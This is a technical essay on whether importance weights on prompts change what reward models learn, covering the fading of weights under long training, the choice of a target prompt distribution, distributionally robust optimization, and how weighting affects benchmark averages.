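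At large margins, the weighted loss on a comparison is approximately

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin. As training continues, the margins grow without limit while ln w stays fixed, so the weights matter less and less.

Suppose the data contains one comparison on A, where the responses differ only in clarity, and one on B, where they differ only in accuracy. A has weight 0.4 and B has weight 1.6. The reward is θ₁ times clarity plus θ₂ times accuracy. With the exponential loss e^(−m), gradient descent from zero in very small steps gives θ₁ = ln(1 + 0.4t) and θ₂ = ln(1 + 1.6t) after training time t.

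| Training time t | θ₁ (clarity) | θ₂ (accuracy) | θ₂ − θ₁ | θ₂/θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 3.71 | 5.08 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.29 | 9.68 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.90 | 14.29 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

The ratio of the parameters starts at 4, which is the ratio of the weights, and falls towards 1, its value under equal weights. If one response in a new pair is clearer by 1.25 units and the other is more accurate by 1 unit, the weighted model scores the more accurate response higher at t = 100 but the clearer one higher at t = 10,000. An unweighted model scores the clearer one higher throughout.

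Soudry and colleagues proved the general result that motivated Byrd and Lipton's experiments. On separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns a linear model towards the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of the parameters. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights cannot change this solution. Giving a comparison a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the copies do not change the smallest margin.

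By the same reasoning, resampling that only repeats B comparisons also loses its effect. Removing comparisons can still have an effect, because it can change which ones have the smallest margin. When Byrd and Lipton removed images of one class, the network's predictions shifted, and weighting did not shift them back.

The optimizer also affects whether weights act. In this example, Adam would cancel the weights from the start, because it rescales each parameter's gradient and each parameter receives its gradient from a single comparison. The weights would still affect parameters that both types of prompt use.

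### What the weights still affect

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, calculated how quickly the weights fade. For a linear model on separable data, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\ln n+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\ln t}.$$

Here n is the number of examples, γ* is the maximum margin, and M limits how extreme the weights can be. The weights w are scaled to sum to 1, and p* is a distribution concentrated on the examples with the smallest margins. The weights affect only the numerator, so they change how fast training converges but not what it converges to. Weights that emphasize the hardest examples make the bound smaller. Convergence is slow whatever the weights, since the bound at 1,000 steps takes until a million steps to halve.

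If part of the data is not separable, the weights permanently affect the fit on that part. Xu and colleagues also extend the maximum-margin result to nonlinear networks trained with a very weak penalty on large parameters. The extension assumes that the network separates the data and that multiplying all its parameters by a constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant. Transformers, the networks used in language models, do not exactly meet the second condition, so the evidence for them comes mainly from experiments such as the one with BERT.

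For a network that has trained for a limited time, Xu and colleagues bound the error on the target distribution by two main terms. One is the share of training examples with margins below some threshold γ, with each example weighted by its density ratio. The other is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_p\big[(q/p)^2\big]}{n}},$$

which is approximately 1/(γ√n_eff), where n_eff is the effective sample size under density-ratio weights. Training weights can lower the bound by increasing the margins on examples that are common in the target distribution.

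Weights also change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but it took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had improved on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting removes the delay but leaves the final solution unchanged. If the same holds for reward models, weights should help most with rare prompt types when training is short.

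### Losses and penalties that keep the effect

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fading to the exponential tail of the logistic loss. They replace it with a tail that falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m. In the clarity and accuracy example, the parameters then approach the direction that minimizes 0.4/θ₁ + 1.6/θ₂ for a given parameter size. At that minimum, each parameter is proportional to the cube root of its weight, so θ₂/θ₁ approaches 4^(1/3), or about 1.59, instead of 1.

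The cube root also explains why, in their model of imbalanced classes, the guarantee of low error requires a weight on the rare class close to the cube of the imbalance, instead of the imbalance itself.

They tested the new loss on images of cats and dogs in a 10:1 ratio and on portraits classified by hair colour, and kept training after the models reached perfect training accuracy. With weights, the new loss beat the weighted logistic loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and the new loss then had a statistically significant advantage only on the cats and dogs.

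Because this remedy changes the tail of the loss, a reward model's fitted reward difference no longer estimates the log odds of a preference. The fit would also change, even on data that no model can separate.

A developer can keep the logistic loss and add an L2 penalty, but the effect of the weights then depends on the penalty's strength. Adding (λ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂²) to the exponential loss in the example gives θ₂/θ₁ = 1.71 at λ = 0.1 and 1.26 at λ = 0.001. Byrd and Lipton object that a developer who has chosen weights for a target distribution has no obvious way to choose the penalty that gives those weights the right effect.

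### How long reward models train

Most comparisons have only one label, so a dataset can be separable even when people disagree. In the running example, 20% of labels on A and 30% on B go against the majority. A model that uses only the prompt type and response lengths gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong, but a network that can distinguish individual comparisons can fit them all. Byrd and Lipton tested a milder case by flipping 5% of the labels in each class. Their network still fitted the training data, and the weights still had little effect on the final predictions.

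Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example in which a single label can determine which response ranks first. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. There is a 27% chance that the third response wins that one comparison. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third response's reward rises, so with enough training it ranks first. This happens whatever positive weight the comparison has. After only one gradient step from equal rewards, each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses, so one comparison has little influence. At that point, weighting a comparison would multiply its effect on the rewards by the weight.

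Zhu and colleagues also trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF prompts and responses labelled by a larger reward model. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, but it kept falling when they moved each label part of the way towards the prediction of the model being trained after every epoch.

Current reward models usually stop at about that point. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports training a reward model with 72 billion parameters for a single epoch, after longer schedules gave worse results. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe one epoch as standard practice in *RewardBench 2*, but they trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs and found that more than one can help. Of the 18 best models they list, one for each combination of starting model and training data, eight had trained for two epochs.

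Smaller projects sometimes train for longer. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses two epochs and limits training to reduce the risk of brittle reward patterns. *OR Else* (2026) uses three epochs on 8,000 comparisons, but trains only about a million parameters on top of a frozen language model.

### The argument that weights are futile

The argument that weights stop having an effect in large networks has four premises: the network can fit every training label, training continues long after it has done so, nothing stops the margins from growing, and the reward that the network then approaches is the same for all positive weights.

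Large reward models probably have the capacity to fit nearly every label, except when two annotators disagree on a pair, since one of the pair's two margins must then be negative. Even so, collecting several labels per pair would not necessarily make prompt weights effective, because a network that can fit each pair separately would match the observed proportions of labels under any positive weights.

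The argument fails because training is too short. In a single pass over distinct comparisons, every update uses a label that the network has not yet seen, so training follows the expected loss rather than the empirical one. Where people disagree, finite reward differences minimize the expected loss, even though the dataset is separable. Two or three passes weaken this protection, but they are still far fewer than the 100 or more that BERT needed. The number of epochs is only a rough guide, because larger networks can memorize labels in fewer passes. A better sign of memorization is a training accuracy, measured after training, that is well above the accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind.

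Regularization probably contributes less than short training. *Nemotron-Cascade* used AdamW with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If its weight decay were 0.1, 1,000 steps would shrink the parameters by only about 0.02%, too little to limit the margins.

The claim that all positive weights lead to the same reward is a theorem for linear models. For large language models, it is an extrapolation from theory and experiments on smaller networks. The theory does cover the Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models, since that is the logistic loss.

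Wang and colleagues, who reweighted the Skywork comparisons, provide direct evidence that weights can change a large reward model. They tested Gemma 2 9B on RM-Bench, a benchmark with a hard part in which the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted. Over five seeds, reweighting raised accuracy on the hard part by 14.2 points and lowered it by 14.0 on the easy part, where style favours the better response. Weights calculated on the 9B model also worked on the 2B and 27B versions. But these weights apply to individual comparisons, so prompt weights might not have the same effect.

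Fading is therefore a poor reason to expect prompt weights to fail in a reward model trained for one or two epochs. The weights may still have little effect if the network is close to well-specified. A developer who trains for longer can apply the weights to the loss on held-out comparisons and use that loss to decide when to stop. The weights keep their effect on this loss because the network never trains on those comparisons.

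### An experiment with weights and epochs

No experiment described so far isolates the effect of prompt weights in a large reward model. Ackermann and colleagues' weights, for example, were nearly uniform. A direct test would use two types of prompt on which people prefer different things, as in the running example, and include some prompts whose type is hard to recognize. Each training comparison would have one label, and each test comparison would have several so that researchers could measure preference probabilities separately on A and B.

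The researchers would train models with B-to-A weight ratios of 1:4, 1:1, 4:1 and 16:1, keeping the mean weight at 1, for 1, 2, 3, 10, 30 and 100 epochs. Each length needs its own run because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so an early checkpoint from a long run differs from a finished short run. Several seeds per setting would show how much models differ when the weights are the same.

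More epochs also mean more updates, so the experiment needs to control for the number of updates. One group of models could make ten passes over 10,000 comparisons while another makes one pass over 100,000, with the same batch size. Both groups would get the same number of updates, but only the first would train on any label more than once.

If the effect of the weights shrinks only in the models trained on repeated comparisons, and shrinks further as training accuracy approaches 100%, the cause is the fitting of individual labels. If the effect shrinks equally in both groups, the network has more likely learned to distinguish A from B. If it persists in both, training still involves a trade-off between the two types of prompt, so the developer's choice of target distribution matters.

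## Choosing the target distribution of prompts

The weight q(x)/p(x) requires a target distribution q, which can't be determined from the training data. The developer has to decide which prompts the reward model should be accurate on. Four common candidates are the prompts used to train the policy, the prompts that users send, equal shares for each topic or group, and the worst case over a set of distributions. In the running example, if the policy trains on 70% A and 30% B, each of these targets gives a different reward for length.

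| Target | Mix (A:B) | Fitted θ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-training prompts | 70:30 | 0.62 | 0.555 | 0.864 |
| Users' requests | 20:80 | −0.41 | 0.835 | 0.632 |
| Equal shares | 50:50 | 0.20 | 0.638 | 0.738 |
| Worst case | 40:60 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

### Policy prompts, users' requests and equal shares

The argument for matching the policy-training prompts is that reinforcement learning uses the reward model only on those prompts. The weights then reflect the developer's choice of prompts for that stage, which may include far more hard mathematics than users ask for. They no longer fit if the developer changes the prompt set or reuses the reward model to choose between responses for users. Matching the prompts also doesn't correct for changes in the responses, because the policy soon writes responses unlike those in the comparisons.

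Matching the prompt distribution to users' requests minimizes the average loss per request, which favours people who send many requests. Suppose 20 people send one A prompt each and four people send 20 B prompts each. The mix is 20% A and 80% B if each request counts equally, but 83% A if each person counts equally, which changes the fitted θ from −0.41 to 0.93. A log of requests also underrepresents tasks that users have given up on because the current model does them badly, and it becomes outdated as users' habits change.

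Using a request log as the target also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on prompt x does harm c(x), the developer can minimize the expected harm by using weights of c(x)q(x)/p(x). If errors on A do four times as much harm as errors on B, the 20:80 mix weighted by harm has the same minimum as a 50:50 mix, and θ returns to 0.20.

Giving topics equal shares keeps large topics from outweighing small ones, but the result depends on how the developer divides prompts into topics. If the developer splits B into quick facts about people and quick facts about places, B's total share rises from 50% to 67% and θ changes from 0.20 to −0.13, although the prompts and preferences are the same. Equal shares can also reduce the effective sample size. The reduction is 45% if nine topics each have 11% of the comparisons and a tenth has 1%.

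### What a mismatch costs

Choosing the wrong target matters only if reward models lose accuracy when the prompts change. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a released reward model on English posts and summaries similar to its training data. They then translated the posts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the preference labels the same.

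| Posts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Unfamiliar prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2.0 points, and unfamiliar responses lowered it by 6.6. The drop from unfamiliar prompts may be small only because the model makes little use of the prompt. A summary has to be judged against its post, yet even when LeVine and colleagues made the posts completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected.

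Outside such experiments, new prompts usually come with new kinds of response. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The same group of people labelled both. On the news articles, the rewards implied by DPO policies were less accurate than those from separately trained reward models.

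They also trained two-billion-parameter reward models on one whole dataset and tested them on another. A model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.7% on its own test set but 58.0% on HH-RLHF, where a model trained on HH-RLHF scored 70.4%. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the UltraFeedback model scored 74.4%, about the same as the 74.1% of a model trained on Arena. How much a mismatch lowers the score therefore varies widely between pairs of datasets.

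More recent models still show the problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, but it also includes, for reference, models trained on each dataset's own labels. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three seeds. Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

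| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model loses 18.4 points when tested on Anthropic Helpful, and 11.7 of those come from training on a different dataset. The other 6.7 reflect a harder or noisier test, since even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores only 72.6% there. Averaged over two model families and six datasets, the loss from training on a different dataset was 5.2 points. Replacing the original labels with those of a much smaller model, by the simplest method, lowered the score by only another 1.2 points.

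Prompt weights could recover only the part of the 5.2 points that comes from prompts, and nobody has measured that part. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses average 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. The labels also come from different sources, since several people graded each HelpSteer3 comparison, while GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues say their experiments don't separate these factors.

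Training on the target dataset does not always give the best results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a Llama model trained on that dataset's own training set scored 89.3%, while one trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons scored 92.6% and one trained on RAIL, a dataset of responsible-AI ratings, scored 96.5%. The other datasets may have had clearer labels or more informative pairs. Weighting comparisons by their similarity to the target would not have provided these advantages.

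In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) changed prompts and preferences separately, using synthetic labels on a dataset of emotional texts. For a model with half a billion parameters trained by ordinary DPO, replacing words in the prompts with synonyms lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and changing the reward function behind the labels lowered it by 3.9. For a model with one billion parameters, the drops were 0.9 and 1.8 points, respectively. The ratio between the two drops depends on how severe each shift was, so it does not carry over to real data. Prompt weights correct the mix of familiar prompt types, which neither change altered.

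### Weights chosen by an adversary

A developer who can't predict the target may prefer to prepare for a bad one. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the highest average loss over a set 𝒬 of possible targets:

$$\min_r\;\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\ell_x(r)\big].$$

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains the reward model as if an adversary looked at the current rewards and chose q from 𝒬 to make the loss as high as possible, with each prompt weighted by q(x)/p(x). In Group DRO, 𝒬 contains mixtures of fixed groups. If it contains every mixture, the adversary puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

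In the running example, the losses of groups A and B differ by ℓ_A(θ) − ℓ_B(θ) = −θ/2, so B has the higher loss when θ is positive and A has the higher loss when θ is negative. In both cases, moving θ towards zero lowers the higher loss, which reaches its minimum at θ = 0, where both losses are ln 2, or 0.693. An ordinary fit gives θ = 0 when annotators choose the longer response half the time overall. This requires a mix of 40% A and 60% B, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. The robust reward model is therefore the ordinary fit with weights of 0.8 on A and 1.2 on B. Its reward does not depend on length, though people care about length on both types of prompt.

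Instead of groups, the developer can allow every distribution within a KL divergence of ρ from the training distribution. For fixed rewards, the adversary then maximizes

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell_x-\lambda\Big(\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-\rho\Big)-\mu\Big(\sum_x q(x)-1\Big),$$

where the multiplier λ enforces the limit on the divergence and μ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives

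$$\ell_x-\lambda\Big(\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}+1\Big)-\mu=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{e^{\ell_x/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\ell_x/\lambda}\big]}.$$

The weights rise exponentially with the loss. They are nearly equal when λ is large and concentrate on the prompts with the highest loss as λ shrinks. With λ = 1, training in the running example settles at a mix of 48% A and 52% B, with θ = 0.16. With λ = 0.1, it settles at 43% A and 57% B, with θ = 0.06. Once the permitted divergence reaches 0.02, the fit is θ = 0, and permitting more changes nothing because the two losses are already equal. The adversary can't add prompts that the training distribution lacks, however much divergence is permitted.

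Other measures of distance give different weights. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies DRO to the reward model itself, recomputing the worst-case weights in every batch. With total variation, the adversary moves a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. In a batch of 64 with ρ = 0.1, that comparison counts 7.4 times as much as before. With the χ² distance, the weights rise linearly with the loss. As long as no weight reaches zero, the effective sample size is n/(1 + 2ρ), so the developer can choose ρ by deciding how much variance to accept.

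Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use the exponential weights in their method KLDPO. Their second method, WDPO, measures how far an adversary would have to move the examples. It has no weights and in practice penalizes the sensitivity of the loss to its inputs. Their bounds on the parameter error shrink as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Cutting the bound tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as much data rather than 100 times. They leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

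In one experiment, they trained models on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text and tested them on preferences that increasingly rewarded angry text. DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences, but both robust methods did better after a large shift. In another, they trained models on pairs of quality scores, such as truthfulness and complexity, and both robust methods beat DPO on all five scores used for testing. These experiments changed the preferences, not the mix of prompts, so they give little evidence about prompt weights.

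They also trained Llama models on general preferences and tested them on public benchmarks. With eight billion parameters, the DPO model scored 62% on following instructions and 3% on mathematics, while the KLDPO models scored 72% to 75% and 22% to 24%, depending on λ. KLDPO did worse on multistep reasoning, scoring 34% to 36% compared with 44% for DPO. The DPO baseline seems to have been unusually weak. Jian and Yang trained the same base model by ordinary DPO, with labels from the same reward model but a different training procedure, and it scored 75.4% on following instructions and 19.5% on mathematics.

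Jian and Yang ran the clearest test of group weights. They sorted examples into six groups by clustering numerical representations of the prompts and responses, then changed the groups' shares at test time. During training, they multiplied each group's weight by an exponential function of its current loss, then updated the model with the new weights. Under the changed shares, accuracy on the worst group went from 76.2% to 76.8% for the smaller model and from 83.44% to 83.39% for the larger one. Weights trade off fit on one group against fit on another, so they would have little effect if the models could already fit all six groups well.

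For the smaller model, shifting the prompts' numerical representations slightly in the direction that most increased the loss raised worst-group accuracy more, to 80.4%. This method trains the model on small variations of its prompts, which reweighting existing comparisons cannot do.

### When a high loss is not an error

The loss can be high because annotators honestly disagree or because some labels are wrong, even when the reward model fits well. In both cases, the adversary puts more weight on comparisons from which the model has little to learn.

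Suppose the model has a separate parameter for each type of prompt, and the data includes a type C on which people choose at random. The lowest possible losses are 0.500 on A, 0.611 on B and 0.693 on C. Group DRO puts all its weight on C, where no reward can lower the loss below 0.693. The worst-case loss is 0.693 for any θ_A from 0 to 3.28, so predicting a 50% preference on A gives the same objective value as predicting 96%, although the true preference is 80%. Limiting how far the weights can move from the training mix avoids this, because A and B keep some weight.

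A better measure subtracts the entropy of the labels from the loss, which leaves only the KL divergence. In the one-parameter example, this changes the worst-case mix from 40:60 to 51:49 and θ from 0 to 0.22, because part of B's higher loss came from disagreement between labels, which no longer counts against the model. But estimating the entropy takes several labels per comparison, and most datasets have only one.

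The problem is worse when the adversary weights individual comparisons, as in KLDPO. The loss is higher on a label that contradicts the model than on one that agrees with it, and the gap equals the reward difference. If the difference is 3 and λ = 1, a wrong label gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of a correct one. If 5% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, those labels get 51% of the weight.

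Correct labels have a similar effect when people disagree. If a share ω of people prefer the first response and the model can set the reward difference d freely, exponential weights on individual comparisons lead to

$$d=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

With λ = 1, every reward difference is half its correct size, and a true preference of 80% becomes a prediction of 67%. Weights that depend only on the prompt would have left it at 80%. This shrinkage may also explain KLDPO's benchmark scores. The eight-billion-parameter models were trained with a λ of 0.005 or 0.01, which shrinks the ideal differences more than a hundredfold. In DPO, small reward differences keep the policy close to the reference model, so KLDPO may only have preserved abilities that the DPO baseline damaged.

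*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* warns that a few mislabelled examples can dominate the exponential weights, and its experiments show how much these weights can hurt. The table gives win rates against reference responses for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with three losses on ranked lists of responses. In the last column, each loss is multiplied by a classifier's estimate of how much the responses resemble those that people prefer, and then the exponential is applied.

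| Task and loss | Ordinary training | Exponential weights | Exponential weights with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, DPO for rankings | 75.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Dialogue, RRHF | 76.5% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| Dialogue, LIRE | 72.8% | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Summarization, DPO for rankings | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.3% |
| Summarization, RRHF | 70.0% | 52.8% | 72.0% |
| Summarization, LIRE | 82.5% | 70.0% | 81.0% |

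Each win rate comes from 400 prompts, so its standard error is about two percentage points. The exponential weights alone gave no clear gain in any row and large losses in three. The method with the classifier beat ordinary training in five of the six rows.

A developer who wants protection against an unknown target is therefore safer using a few large groups defined by prompt than individual comparisons, because averaging within a group dilutes the effect of single bad labels. The groups should also have similar levels of disagreement, or the developer should estimate the disagreement and subtract it. Even then, optimizing for the worst case favours some users over others. In the running example, it lowers the loss on A but raises the loss for users whose requests are 80% B to 0.693, from the 0.673 they could have had.

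### Prompt weights in benchmark averages

Developers often choose between reward models by their average accuracy on a benchmark, which also depends on how the prompts are weighted. Lin, Seto and colleagues compared reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on different datasets, using RewardBench and weighting its four sections equally.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average, equal sections | Average, 40% safety |
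|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 95.8% | 46.6% | 52.4% | 83.0% | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 89.3% | 40.4% | 74.1% | 70.3% | 68.5% | 69.6% |

When all four sections have equal weight, the UltraFeedback model leads by 0.9 points. If safety has 40% of the weight and each other section has 20%, the HH-RLHF model leads by 3.6 points. The lead changes when safety's weight passes 28%, three points above its weight in the usual average. For a developer whose users rarely send dangerous requests, safety might have 10% of the weight and each other section 30%, and the UltraFeedback model would then lead by 5.4 points.

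Ranks can also change without anyone choosing new weights, depending on whether the average is over datasets or over comparisons. When the three helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues used are weighted equally, the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 ranks first at 71.3%, followed by those trained on UltraFeedback at 71.1% and Anthropic Helpful at 70.6%. These gaps are within the variation between seeds. The test sets differ in size, with 915 comparisons from HelpSteer3, 1,728 from UltraFeedback and 2,332 from Anthropic Helpful. Pooling all the comparisons reverses the order, with the Anthropic Helpful model first at 71.3%, the UltraFeedback model second at 70.3% and the HelpSteer3 model last at 68.7%.

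Published accuracies for each section let a developer replace the benchmark's weights with their own target shares. The new average is less reliable the more the prompts within each section differ from the developer's target prompts. For example, accuracy on a safety section made up of obvious requests for weapons gives little information about accuracy on borderline medical questions.
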